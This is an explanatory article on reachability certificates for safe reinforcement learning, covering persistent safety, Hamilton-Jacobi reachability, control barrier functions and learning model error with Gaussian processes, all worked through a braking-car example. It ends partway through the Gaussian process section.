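# Reachability certificates for safe reinforcement learning: which states stay safe when the model may be wrong

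## What it means for a state to be persistently safe

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or a vehicle, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints that the agent must respect, such as keeping clear of obstacles. An agent that meets its constraints now may not be able to keep meeting them. For example, a car that hasn't reached a wall may already be moving too fast to stop in time. A state is persistently safe if an agent starting there can keep within its constraints forever.

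Reachability analysis, a set of control theory methods, computes which states are persistently safe when engineers know exactly how the system moves. Reinforcement learning usually lacks that knowledge and has to estimate the system's behaviour from data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compute or learn a reachability certificate, a value that the agent uses to decide whether a state or an action is persistently safe. If the model behind the certificate is inaccurate, the agent can classify a state as safe even though a crash from it is certain. The certificate's usefulness then depends on what "persistently safe" means, and the literature gives the phrase several meanings that are equivalent only when the model is exact and nothing is random.

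### States, policies and the constraint function

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) describe in their survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. A state s describes the system completely at one moment. For a car approaching a wall, the state is the car's speed and its distance from the wall. An action a is something the agent can do, in this case braking with a chosen force. The dynamics give the next state, or a probability distribution over next states, for each state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. The process also includes rewards and a discount factor γ, just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A dynamics model is an estimate of the dynamics, such as a formula from physics or a neural network trained on recorded transitions.

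A constraint function h represents the safety constraint by assigning a number to each state s. The state satisfies the constraint when h(s) is at or below zero and violates it when h(s) is positive. For the car, h can be minus the gap. Many control papers use the opposite sign, so that positive numbers mean safe.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the definitions that much later work uses, for dynamics and policies without randomness. The feasible set of a policy π contains every state from which π never violates the constraint. The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy never violates it; control theory calls this set the viability kernel. To test for membership it is enough to look at the worst moment of the future, and that gives the safety value:

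V^π(s) = the maximum of h(s_t) over t = 0, 1, 2, …, starting from s and following π.

If a trajectory satisfies the constraint at its worst moment, it satisfies it at every moment, so the feasible set of π is exactly the set of states where V^π(s) ≤ 0. Minimising V^π(s) over policies gives the best achievable safety value, V*(s), and the largest feasible set is the set of states where V*(s) ≤ 0. Control theorists compute this set by working backward from the states that already violate the constraint.

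### A car that has not crashed and cannot stop

Emergency braking is a common example because the answer is easy to check by hand. Consider a car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² at most. A car at speed v with braking b needs v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 400/16, or 25 m. If the wall is 22 m away, the car has not hit anything, and h = −22 satisfies the constraint. Yet even full braking, the best any policy can do, brings the car to the wall after about 1.6 seconds at nearly 7 m/s. The car satisfies its constraint at every instant until then, although the collision is already unavoidable.

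If h = −d, where d is the gap to the wall, and the calculation lets the car pass through the wall, the safety value is V* = v²/(2b) − d. At 22 m the value is +3, so the car would overshoot by 3 metres. At 30 m it is −5, so the car would stop with 5 metres to spare. The value is zero at the last point where braking still works.

The feasible set of a policy can be much smaller than the largest feasible set. A driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from the same speed, so a gap of 40 m is outside that policy's feasible set but inside the largest one. This matters for learning agents because their policies start out poor, and a state from which the current policy fails may be recoverable under a better one. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a braking experiment in which the feasible region grew during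 training. After 50 training steps, the policy drove the car into states from which a violation was inevitable, but after 10,000 steps it kept the car within its constraint.

Even the stopping distance in the example depends on a model. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes the car by a discrete-time rule in which the speed stays constant during each step and drops at the end of it. With steps of 0.1 seconds, that rule gives a stopping distance of 26 m instead of 25 m. Here the error happens to be on the cautious side.

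Terminology also varies between papers, as Yang and colleagues complain. In model predictive control, where a computer re-solves a short planning problem at every step, "feasible" usually means that the planning problem has a solution. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) calls a state feasible when the expected cost from it stays under a limit, which is weaker than never violating the constraint. Yu, Ma and colleagues call a policy feasible if its feasible set is non-empty, so a single safe state is enough.

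### Why a limit on expected cost does not pick out these states

Most algorithms in safe reinforcement learning work with a different constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and count the expected cumulative cost among the most popular. The designer attaches a cost c to each step, for instance 1 when h(s) is positive and 0 otherwise, and demands that the expected discounted total stay under a threshold η:

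E[c(s_0) + γ·c(s_1) + γ²·c(s_2) + …] ≤ η.

The attraction is practical. The total has the same structure as the expected reward, so the machinery that estimates one also estimates the other.

Yu, Ma and colleagues object that a cumulative cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trip, whereas a car has to keep its distance at every moment. Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 that ends the trip adds 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, to the total, so a threshold of 0.01 accepts a policy that crashes at step 500 every time. The expected cost also averages over starting states. If one start in a hundred leads to an immediate crash and the other ninety-nine never lead to one, the average is 0.01 and the policy still passes.

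Cumulative cost can express persistent safety in some cases. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the expected cost from a state is zero if and only if the policy keeps that state persistently safe. Costs are never negative, so a total of zero means there were no violations. Ganai, Gong and colleagues also find that a threshold above zero, which is what designers usually choose, is incompatible with a hard constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) shows that a suitably designed cost function can make a cumulative limit imply the state constraint, though it excludes some states that are in fact safe. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 on that number thus keeps the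 probability of a violation at or below 1%. The bound is conservative, since one run with fifty violating steps counts fifty times.

Requiring the expected cost to be zero in every state is correct in theory but hard to learn. Hao and colleagues point out that the cost signal becomes sparse as violations become rare. The expected cost is also exactly zero everywhere inside the feasible set, so it is the same for a car with half a metre to spare as for one with fifty metres, and a learned estimate is rarely exactly zero. The safety value preserves this margin but, as Ganai, Gong and colleagues point out, it counts only the worst violation. Once a large violation is unavoidable, a policy can add any number of smaller ones without changing the safety value, and an improvement that doesn't reduce the worst violation produces no learning signal.

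Hao and colleagues trained four expected-cost methods on the braking task and tested each from the same 15 starting states. Three of them (PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP) failed to stop in time from at least one start. The fourth, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), stopped in time from all of them, but at a mean cost 39% above the optimum. Hao and colleagues' own method, which learns a discounted measure of future violation in place of the usual cost, also stopped in time from every start and came within about 1% of the optimum. Fifteen starts on one simple task is a small test, but the CPO result shows that an expected-cost method can end up persistently safe even though its constraint doesn't require it.

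The gap was wider on PointGoal, a simulated navigation task. Near the end of training, CPO violated the constraint in about 50% of episodes, PPO-Lagrangian in about 47% and the new method in about 5%. These figures are harder to interpret than those from the braking test, because the violations could mean either that a method missed its cost limit or that the limit was loose enough to permit them.

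Some constraints should limit a total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. How the car spreads that use over the trip does not matter. Yu, Ma and colleagues explain that reachability can handle this case too. If the remaining budget is part of the state and h is the negative of that budget, "never overspend" becomes an ordinary constraint that must hold at every step.

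### Four meanings when the model may be wrong

Suppose now that the braking figure of 8 m/s² came from a model and that the real car, on a wet road, manages only 6 m/s². It then needs 400/12, or 33.3 m, to stop. A certificate computed from the model accepts every gap of 25 m or more, so it falsely certifies those between 25 and 33.3 m, classing them as persistently safe when they are not. At 30 m the model gives a safety value of −5, meaning five metres to spare, but the true value is +3.3 and the car hits the wall at more than 6 m/s.

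The width of this band grows with the square of the car's speed. For these two braking figures it is v²/48, which is about 2 m at 10 m/s, 8 m at 20 m/s and 19 m at 30 m/s. The same error in one physical parameter is therefore nearly harmless at low speed but very dangerous at high speed. A model that is accurate on average over its data may still be wrong about a great many states near the boundary that the certificate is meant to locate.

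With a fallible model in play, a claim of persistent safety can mean at least four things.

A state is **safe under the model as given** if some policy can satisfy the constraint forever from that state, assuming the system behaves exactly as the model predicts. For the car, this means a gap of at least 25 m. This is a mathematical claim about the model, and it applies to the road only as far as the model is accurate.

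A state is robustly persistently safe if, starting from it, some policy satisfies the constraint under every disturbance in a bounded set. The designer chooses this set, which is the range of model errors and outside forces that the agent must withstand. The survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert treats the safety value as the outcome of a game. The agent picks actions to keep the worst future value of h low, while an imagined adversary picks disturbances to raise it. The state is safe only if the agent can satisfy the constraint despite the adversary. If braking deceleration may lie anywhere between 6 and 8 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop.

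A robust certificate for braking between 6 and 8 m/s² protects against the wet road, but it also rejects a state 30 m away on a dry road, where the car could have stopped with room to spare. The survey describes this excess caution as a persistent difficulty of the worst-case approach. The certificate also gives no guarantee outside its range. On ice that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop, so the robust certificate is wrong at 35 m, just as the naive one was at 30 m.

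**Safe with some probability over random transitions.** When the dynamics are random, as when each stretch of road may grip well or badly, the designer requires the chance of violation to be small. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state remain in the safe set at every step up to a horizon T. They stress that a limit on expected cumulative cost is not equivalent to this requirement, although it can imply it if the cost is chosen suitably. Their probability also averages over starting states, so it describes a policy under its usual starting conditions. A claim about one state has to use that state as the starting point.

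Ganai, Gong and colleagues do fix it, and they define, for each state, the probability that a policy starting there ever violates the constraint. In most of the state space, a state is then no longer simply inside or outside the feasible set, because even the best policy may carry some risk. They consider requiring zero risk everywhere too conservative to be useful.

**A state can be safe with some confidence that the models derived from data include the true one.** The uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that the true dynamics are fixed and more data would reveal them. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) warn that an agent with too little data may mistake unsafe states for safe ones, so they constrain a quantile of the predicted safety value instead of its mean. As an example of a formal confidence statement,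 suppose an engineer uses test stops to estimate that the braking deceleration is between 6 and 8 m/s², with a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. A robust certificate for that interval is then correct with 95% confidence.

This kind of confidence is different from a probability over random transitions, although both are given as percentages. If grip varies at random and each approach to the wall carries a 1% risk, about one approach in a hundred ends in a crash. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the engineer's interval misses the true figure. If the interval contains it, every certified approach succeeds. If not, the car may crash from the same certified gap every time it tries. Repetition averages out the first risk but not the second, which is also shared by all the cars in a fleet of a thousand that use the same learned model.

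A real system usually has both random dynamics and uncertainty from limited data, so a careful safety claim includes a number for each: with confidence 1 − α over the data, the probability of a violation within T steps is at most δ. The spread of predictions from several neural networks does not justify a value of α unless it has been shown to cover the truth at least as often as claimed.

### Why a probability of safety needs a finite horizon

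If a state is safe under a given model or robustly safe, that guarantee holds forever, because the agent can always move from one persistently safe state to another. Confidence in a set of models also stays the same over time, because the same unknown dynamics govern every step. The engineer's 95% confidence applies as much after an hour as after a second, provided the car and the road don't change.

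When transitions are random, a small risk at each step can accumulate. Suppose that at every step, whatever the agent does, it has at least a probability e of violating the constraint, given that it has not done so already. The probability of surviving T steps without a violation is then at most (1 − e)^T. With e = 0.001 and T = 10,000, this is about 0.00005, so an agent that makes ten decisions a second is almost certain to violate the constraint within seventeen minutes. To survive those 10,000 steps with probability 0.99, the risk per step has to fall to about one in a million.

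As T goes to infinity, the bound goes to zero for every positive e. Under such dynamics, no state is persistently safe with positive probability under any policy. The definition then no longer distinguishes a car on a clear road from one about to hit a wall, though it can over a finite horizon.

The argument depends on a risk that never dies away. A car that has stopped and stays parked faces no further risk from its brakes, so its chance of remaining safe forever can be well above zero. More generally, a system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever if the risks at successive steps shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A robot that must keep walking or a drone that must keep flying cannot end its risk by stopping.

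An endless horizon also makes learning harder in principle. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for safety specifications. This means no algorithm can guarantee finding a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples fixed in advance without knowledge of the transition probabilities. The difficulty is that even a tiny constant chance of failure at each step reduces the probability of surviving forever to 0. For example, a system that never fails and an otherwise identical one that fails with probability one in a billion at each step will almost certainly look the same over ten thousand recorded steps. The first survives forever with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, so an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce the largest possible error in the estimated survival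 probability.

Guarantees become possible again once the designer knows something about the system beforehand. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) describes one algorithm that requires the time the system takes to settle into a steady state, and another that requires the smallest probability any possible transition can have. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) cites earlier work that also concluded that such statistical guarantees require some information about the system. For example, if every possible transition happens at least once in a thousand tries on average, then a possible crash has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of going unseen in 6,900 tries of the same action in the same state. It is not clear how anyone would find this smallest probability for a physical system with continuous states.

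A finite horizon can also miss violations that happen after it ends. The braking car that starts 22 m from the wall cannot avoid hitting it, but takes 1.6 seconds to get there. Over a one-second horizon, its probability of satisfying the constraint is 1, so a certificate with that horizon would pass it. Yang and colleagues show the same failure in a planner that looks five steps ahead with no condition on where the plan must end. The car pursues its objective until braking can no longer prevent the violation. The horizon must therefore be long enough to include any violation that is already unavoidable. Where that is impractical, planners add a terminal constraint, which requires the last planned state to lie in a set that the designer already knows to be persistently safe. Computing that set still requires an infinite horizon.

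## Exact safe sets for a known model, to 2017

A planner that uses a terminal constraint needs a set of states from which an agent can stay safe forever, and it has to find that set with a finite calculation. Instead of following trajectories to infinity, control theorists look for a set of safe states where every state has some action that keeps the agent in the set. An agent that starts in the set can stay there forever by taking such an action at every step.

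### Viability kernels and invariant sets

Jean-Pierre Aubin set out the theory in his 1991 book *Viability Theory*. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) calls a set a viability domain if it has the one-step property and lies within the constraints. Every state in the union of two viability domains keeps its safe action, so the union is also a viability domain. There is therefore a largest viability domain, called the viability kernel, which reinforcement learning papers call the largest feasible set.

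Control engineers call the one-step property controlled invariance. The largest set of states that has this property under every disturbance in a bounded set is the discriminating kernel. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) notes that without the disturbance, this kernel reduces to the viability kernel.

In continuous time there is no next step, so the property becomes a condition on velocities. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* proves that, for a system without control inputs, the kernel is the largest closed set within the constraints where the velocity at every point leads into the set or along its edge. With control inputs, only one action at each point needs to give such a velocity. For example, the braking car moves along the edge if it brakes fully, at 8 m/s², from 20 m/s when the wall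 is 25 m away, which is exactly its stopping distance. Half a second later it is travelling at 16 m/s with 16 m left, which is again exactly its stopping distance.

The procedure for finding the kernel starts with every state that satisfies the constraint. Each round removes the states from which every action leads out of the current set. After k rounds, the states that remain are those from which the agent can satisfy the constraint for at least k more steps. If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the kernel. This must eventually happen when the set of states is finite, because every earlier round removes at least one state. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000) trace the procedure to a problem about digital circuits that Alonzo Church posed in 1962.

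### The backward recursion, worked by hand

Removing states gives a yes or no for each one. The safety value also gives the margin, and a similar recursion computes it:

V_0(s) = h(s)

V_{k+1}(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of max over d of V_k(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows s under action a and disturbance d. V_k(s) is the worst constraint value over the present and the next k steps, assuming the best actions and the worst disturbances. When a sweep, or one pass over all the states, changes nothing, V is the safety value for the infinite future.

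A simplified version of the braking car is small enough to solve by hand. The gap d to the wall is a whole number, and the speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3. In each step the car first moves v units, so d′ = d − v, and then changes its speed by at most 1. The constraint function is h = −d, and for now there is no disturbance. The table gives the smallest safe gap at each speed, as computed by the recursion.

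| Sweep | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Before the first sweep, any gap of zero or more counts as safe. The first sweep accounts for the next move, so a car at speed 3 needs a gap of 3 units. In the second sweep, the car moves 3 units and slows to speed 2, which needs 2 more units according to the previous row, for a total of 5. By the third sweep, the requirement at speed 2 has risen to 3, so the total is 6. The fourth sweep changes nothing. A state's safety value V is the required gap minus the actual gap, so a car at speed 3 with a gap of 8 has V = −2, meaning it has two units to spare.

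Now suppose a disturbance can add up to one unit of travel in each step the car moves. The required gap at speed 3 grows from 0 to 4, then 7, then 9, and stays at 9. The car moves for three steps before it halts, and the disturbance can add one unit in each.

Some disturbances leave no safe states. If this one could also push a stopped car forward by a unit per step, the required gaps would grow without limit from sweep to sweep, and the kernel would be empty. For a bounded constraint set that every trajectory eventually leaves, *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* defines a fallback, the "viability core", which contains the states from which the system can stay in the set longest.

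The starting value V_0 = h also matters. If the recursion starts with V = 100 in every state of the toy grid, the first sweep gives 100 everywhere, the recursion stops, and every state counts as unsafe. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, prove that the converged value is never below the true one, whatever the starting guess, so any error is on the cautious side. They also prove that a guess at or below the true value converges to exactly the true value. The constraint function h is always such a guess, because the true value is the worst h from the present onward, which can't be better than h now.

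Herbert and colleagues wanted to save time by starting from guesses other than h. When a quadcopter's mass changes, for instance, the old safety value is usually closer to the new one than h is. In their examples, starting from the old value was 1.6 times faster than starting from h.

### The game between the agent and the disturbance

In the recursion, the agent chooses an action first and the disturbance then responds to it. Tomlin and colleagues use this order because it gives the environment the advantage. Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors and a disturbance can block either one. In the worst case, the robot collides if it has to choose first, but it gets through if it can see which door is blocked before choosing. In general, the value is at least as high when the agent moves first as when the disturbance does, so the result is at least as cautious. The order makes no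 difference for the toy car, because the extra unit of travel does the same harm whatever the car does.

In continuous time neither side moves first, so the theory limits what the disturbance can depend on. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) restricts the disturbance to nonanticipative strategies, which can respond to the agent's current action but not to its future ones. If two control signals are identical up to some moment, the disturbance's responses to them must also be identical up to that moment.

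Mitchell and colleagues also considered the alternatives. If both sides had to fix their whole plans in advance, the agent could not react to the current state, as real controllers do. If the disturbance knew all the agent's future actions, it could respond to them in advance, which wind or a road surface cannot do. The nonanticipative rule lets the disturbance respond to the current state, as a real controller does, and also to the agent's current action, so it may make the unsafe set larger than necessary but never smaller. CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group, describes the difference this extra information makes as small. It disappears when the agent and the disturbance affect the motion separately.

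The disturbance doesn't have to be an opponent. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that wind doesn't react to a controller, but one of the possible winds will happen to be the worst for the control the agent chose. In a highway example from Tomlin and colleagues, one group of vehicles follows another. The followers control their own acceleration, and the disturbance is the acceleration of the group ahead, which they can't know in advance.

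This treatment can be too pessimistic when an unknown quantity is constant. Mitchell and colleagues point out that their method allows an uncertain parameter to jump between values at any time. A drone in a steady wind of unknown direction would have to stay safe even if the wind could reverse at any moment.

### The equation in continuous time

As the time step shrinks towards zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which gives Hamilton-Jacobi reachability its name. In the form used in the survey by Ganai and colleagues, with the horizon ending at time T, it is

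0 = max{ h(s) − V(s,t), ∂V/∂t + min over a of max over d of ∇V · f(s,a,d) }, with V(s,T) = h(s).

The function f gives the rate of change of each component of the state, and the gradient ∇V gives the direction in which V rises fastest. Their dot product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The term with the minimum and maximum is the Hamiltonian. At least one of the two expressions inside the outer maximum must be zero. If the first is zero, the worst moment is now. If the second is zero, the worst moment is still ahead, and V stays constant along the trajectory while both sides act optimally. When V converges as the horizon grows, the time derivative drops out and V(s) is the infinite-horizon safety value.

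The formula for the braking car, V = v²/16 − d, satisfies the equation. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so V changes at rate v + (v/8)·a. Full braking, a = −8, gives the lowest possible rate, zero. The equation's first expression is −v²/16, which is never positive, so the larger of the two expressions is zero, as required.

For most systems, V has kinks, where it has no gradient. For example, a car heading for the middle of an obstacle may do equally well by swerving left or right, and V has a kink where the two options tie. Mathematicians handle kinks with a generalised notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which is well defined even there.

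Finding an equation that was both correct and practical took several attempts. Mitchell and colleagues write that the version in Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry's paper could have discontinuous solutions, which were hard to compute accurately. A modified version worked numerically but was wrong for some problems with nonconvex sets.

A game scored only on its final state misses earlier violations, because the agent could enter the forbidden region and leave it before time runs out. In their proof, Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance freeze the motion at any moment, so a trajectory that has entered the forbidden region cannot leave it. The term h(s) − V(s,t) in the equation above has the same effect.

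The researchers tested the method on two aircraft at the same altitude, with one trying to come within a set distance of the other. The problem has three dimensions, two for relative position and one for relative heading. Compared with the exact solution, which was already available, the largest error was about one grid cell and the average was under 3% of a cell. They then checked about 1,600 cases from air traffic over northern California and Nevada. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. This is good evidence that the method works with a simple model of aircraft in level flight, where other studies had already found such models accurate enough.

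The theory is still developing. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove its central results for moving targets and constraints, assuming only that the functions describing them are continuous. They also show that when the value V is negative, the agent has a successful reply to every strategy of the disturbance, and when V is positive, some strategy of the disturbance defeats everything the agent can do. Their result doesn't settle the case V = 0, which for the braking car means stopping exactly at the wall.

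### The least restrictive safety filter

Once V is available, an agent can pursue any goal inside the safe set. *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems* (Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry, 1999) derives the least restrictive controllers that satisfy the safety requirement, then optimises performance among them. Such a controller assigns a set of permitted actions to each state. A safety filter built this way accepts any proposed action while V is negative. When V reaches zero, it replaces the proposed action with the one that minimises the Hamiltonian. For the car, that action is full braking.

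In discrete time, the filter permits every action whose worst possible next state has V ≤ 0. Without a disturbance, if the toy car is at speed 2 with a gap of 8, its next gap will be 6. That is enough for speed 3, so the filter lets it accelerate. With a gap of 7 it may hold its speed but not accelerate, and with a gap of 3 it has to brake. If the disturbance can add a unit of travel, the car can't accelerate at a gap of 8 either, because it could then be at speed 3 with a gap of 5, when it needs 9.

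Looking one step ahead also matters on real hardware. A car at 20 m/s whose computer checks the state every 0.1 seconds travels 2 m between checks. If its filter waited until it measured V = 0, the car could already be 2 m past the point where the filter needed to act.

The filter works with any controller, including a policy that is still learning, which made it attractive for reinforcement learning. It can also intervene abruptly. When a car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, the filter does nothing until the gap is 25 m and then brakes at full force.

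### Control barrier functions

Computing V means solving for the whole future. A control barrier function is a certificate that an engineer can check one state at a time. It is a function B that replaces h and has to meet two conditions, given here in the sign convention where negative means safe. Wherever B(s) ≤ 0, the constraint must be satisfied, and some available action must achieve

dB/dt ≤ −κ·B(s),

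where κ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Inside the set, B is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and B may rise, but more slowly as it nears zero. At the boundary B may not rise at all. An agent that keeps to the inequality therefore never leaves the set. Outside the set the same inequality would force B back down towards zero, which gives some robustness if a disturbance pushes the agent out.

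The constraint function h usually fails this test. For the car, h = −d fails because it rises at rate v at the wall, whatever the brakes do. The function B = v²/8 − d passes and is a valid barrier function because it is the safety value of a driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s². The set it certifies is much smaller than the viability kernel.

Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain why barrier functions became popular despite this. The filter searches the actions that satisfy the inequality for the one closest to the proposed action. In many robot models the action enters the dynamics linearly, so the search is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that small onboard computers can solve in real time.

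The definition provides no method for finding B. Experts usually write one by hand, and it may be too cautious in some states and unsafe in others. For example, the rule "keep a two-second gap" corresponds to B = 2v − d. This is too cautious at 10 m/s, where it requires 20 m although the car can stop in 6.25 m, and unsafe at 40 m/s, where it allows 80 m although the car needs 100 m to stop.

Tonkens and Herbert repair such candidates by starting the backward recursion from them instead of from h. They prove that each sweep gives a function at least as safe as the one before, and that the result is a valid certificate once the recursion converges. In simulations, the method enlarged sets that were too cautious and corrected unsafe ones.

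They build on earlier work by Choi and colleagues, who introduced the control barrier-value function. This function resembles the safety value, except that the constraint value τ seconds ahead is multiplied by e^(κτ). The multiplier is positive, so it doesn't change the constraint value's sign, and the certified set is still the entire viability kernel. Inside the set, the multiplier changes the function so that it satisfies the barrier inequality with the chosen κ.

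When the same car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 40 m from the wall, V = v²/16 − d is −15, and the least restrictive filter does nothing. Applying the barrier inequality to this V with κ = 1 per second instead limits the rise in V to 15 per second, so the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. If it brakes only as hard as the inequality requires, it has slowed to about 17 m/s by the time the gap is 25 m, and the required braking has risen to about 5 m/s². The full 8 m/s² is required only where V = 0. The car can still use the whole safe set, but it approaches the edge gradually.

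The two approaches can also be linked by starting from the states an agent occupies instead of those it must avoid. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) proves that a suitably defined forward reachable tube is the smallest robustly invariant set containing a given set of states. The viability kernel is instead the largest invariant set within the constraints.

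### How the cost grows with dimension

A computer cannot store V for every point of a continuous space, so it stores V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension and eight bytes per point, a three-dimensional system needs a million points, or 8 megabytes, and a six-dimensional one needs 10^12 points, or 8 terabytes. A full model of a quadrotor, with position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates, has twelve dimensions and would need 10^24 points.

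In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three dimensions, while four or five were slow but feasible. Nearly two decades later, the survey by Ganai and colleagues still puts the practical limit for grid methods at six dimensions. Faster hardware can raise this limit only a little, because each extra dimension multiplies the number of cells by 100. It does speed up small problems, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on a graphics processor aboard the robot.

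The grid also limits accuracy. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) explains that the set-removal procedure becomes practical only on a grid, and that the result approaches the true kernel as the spacing goes to zero. At any finite spacing, a grid method can mark unsafe states as safe or safe states as unsafe. Mitchell and colleagues say this of their own solver, which aims for accuracy rather than caution. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a computed viability kernel can include unsafe states, and offers a method that errs only on the cautious side at any resolution. Some earlier viability schemes also guaranteed the direction of their error. Without such a guarantee, a method can certify unsafe states near the boundary even when the model is perfect. Halving the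 grid spacing in three dimensions multiplies the running time by at least eight.

Bansal and colleagues review several methods that, by 2017, could get past the limit for particular systems. Some systems can be decomposed into smaller parts that are solved separately and recombined. If a ten-dimensional system splits into two four-dimensional parts and one two-dimensional part, the grids need about 2 × 10^8 cells in total instead of 10^20. Researchers used decomposition to compute exact sets for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor near hover.

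When the parts are coupled through a shared state, the calculation can treat that state as a disturbance, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller. Linear systems have faster methods that need no grid. Neural networks were also beginning to replace grids, but only on systems with two or three dimensions and without a general guarantee.

### A known model and a known disturbance set

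All these methods assume that the engineer knows the function f and the bounds on the disturbance. The calculation checks neither assumption. Suppose the toy car's disturbance can add two units of travel per moving step, but the engineer allowed for only one. The true requirement at speed 3 is then 12, and the certificate wrongly labels gaps of 9, 10 and 11 as safe. The recursion converges after the same number of sweeps as before, and its output contains no sign of the error.

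A useful certificate needs a disturbance set large enough to cover the real errors but small enough to leave the agent room to act. In 2014, researchers began estimating that set from data the robot collected while operating.

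## Learning how wrong the model is, 2014 to 2018

An engineer who picks the disturbance set by hand can make it too wide or too narrow. On the wet road from the braking example, the car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the set covers every deceleration from 2 to 8 m/s², the certificate requires a gap of 100 m, three times what the car needs. If it covers only 7 to 8 m/s², the certificate classifies every gap of 28.6 m or more as safe, although the car crashes when the gap is under 33.3 m.

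In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues have the robot measure its model error and derive the disturbance set from the measurements. The framework extends a 2014 paper by Akametalu and several of the same researchers. An earlier planner by Aswani and colleagues used data to improve performance but kept a fixed model for safety. Fisac and colleagues object that a fixed safety model at best restricts exploration and at worst fails to keep the real robot safe.

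### Gaussian process regression

The robot can measure its model error only at states it visits, but the certificate needs a range for the error at every state. Gaussian process regression supplies both an estimate and a measure of uncertainty between the measurements. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite number of points jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. The engineer specifies a mean function, often zero for a model error, and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the values at x and x′. Fisac and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel, which in one dimension is

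k(x, x′) = σ_f² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here σ_f is the standard deviation before any data arrive, and the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the values at two points become unrelated as the points move apart. Suppose the robot has collected a list y of measurements, each with noise of standard deviation σ_n. With a zero prior mean, the rules of conditional probability give a new mean and variance at every x:

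μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x)

The matrix K contains the covariances between the measured points, the vector k(x) contains those between x and each measured point, and I is the identity matrix. With a single measurement at x₁, the inverse matrix is 1/(σ_f² + σ_n²), so the formulas are easy to evaluate by hand.

Suppose an engineer tests the car's brakes once, at 10 m/s, and finds them 0.8 m/s² weaker than the model predicts. The prior standard deviation is 1 m/s², the noise is 0.1 m/s² and the length scale is 5 m/s. The table gives the estimated braking shortfall, in m/s², at three speeds.

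| Speed | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.99 |
| 15 m/s | 0.48 | 0.80 | −1.08 to 2.04 |
| 25 m/s | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.95 to 1.97 |

The test has almost settled the question at 10 m/s and has told the engineer next to nothing about 25 m/s.

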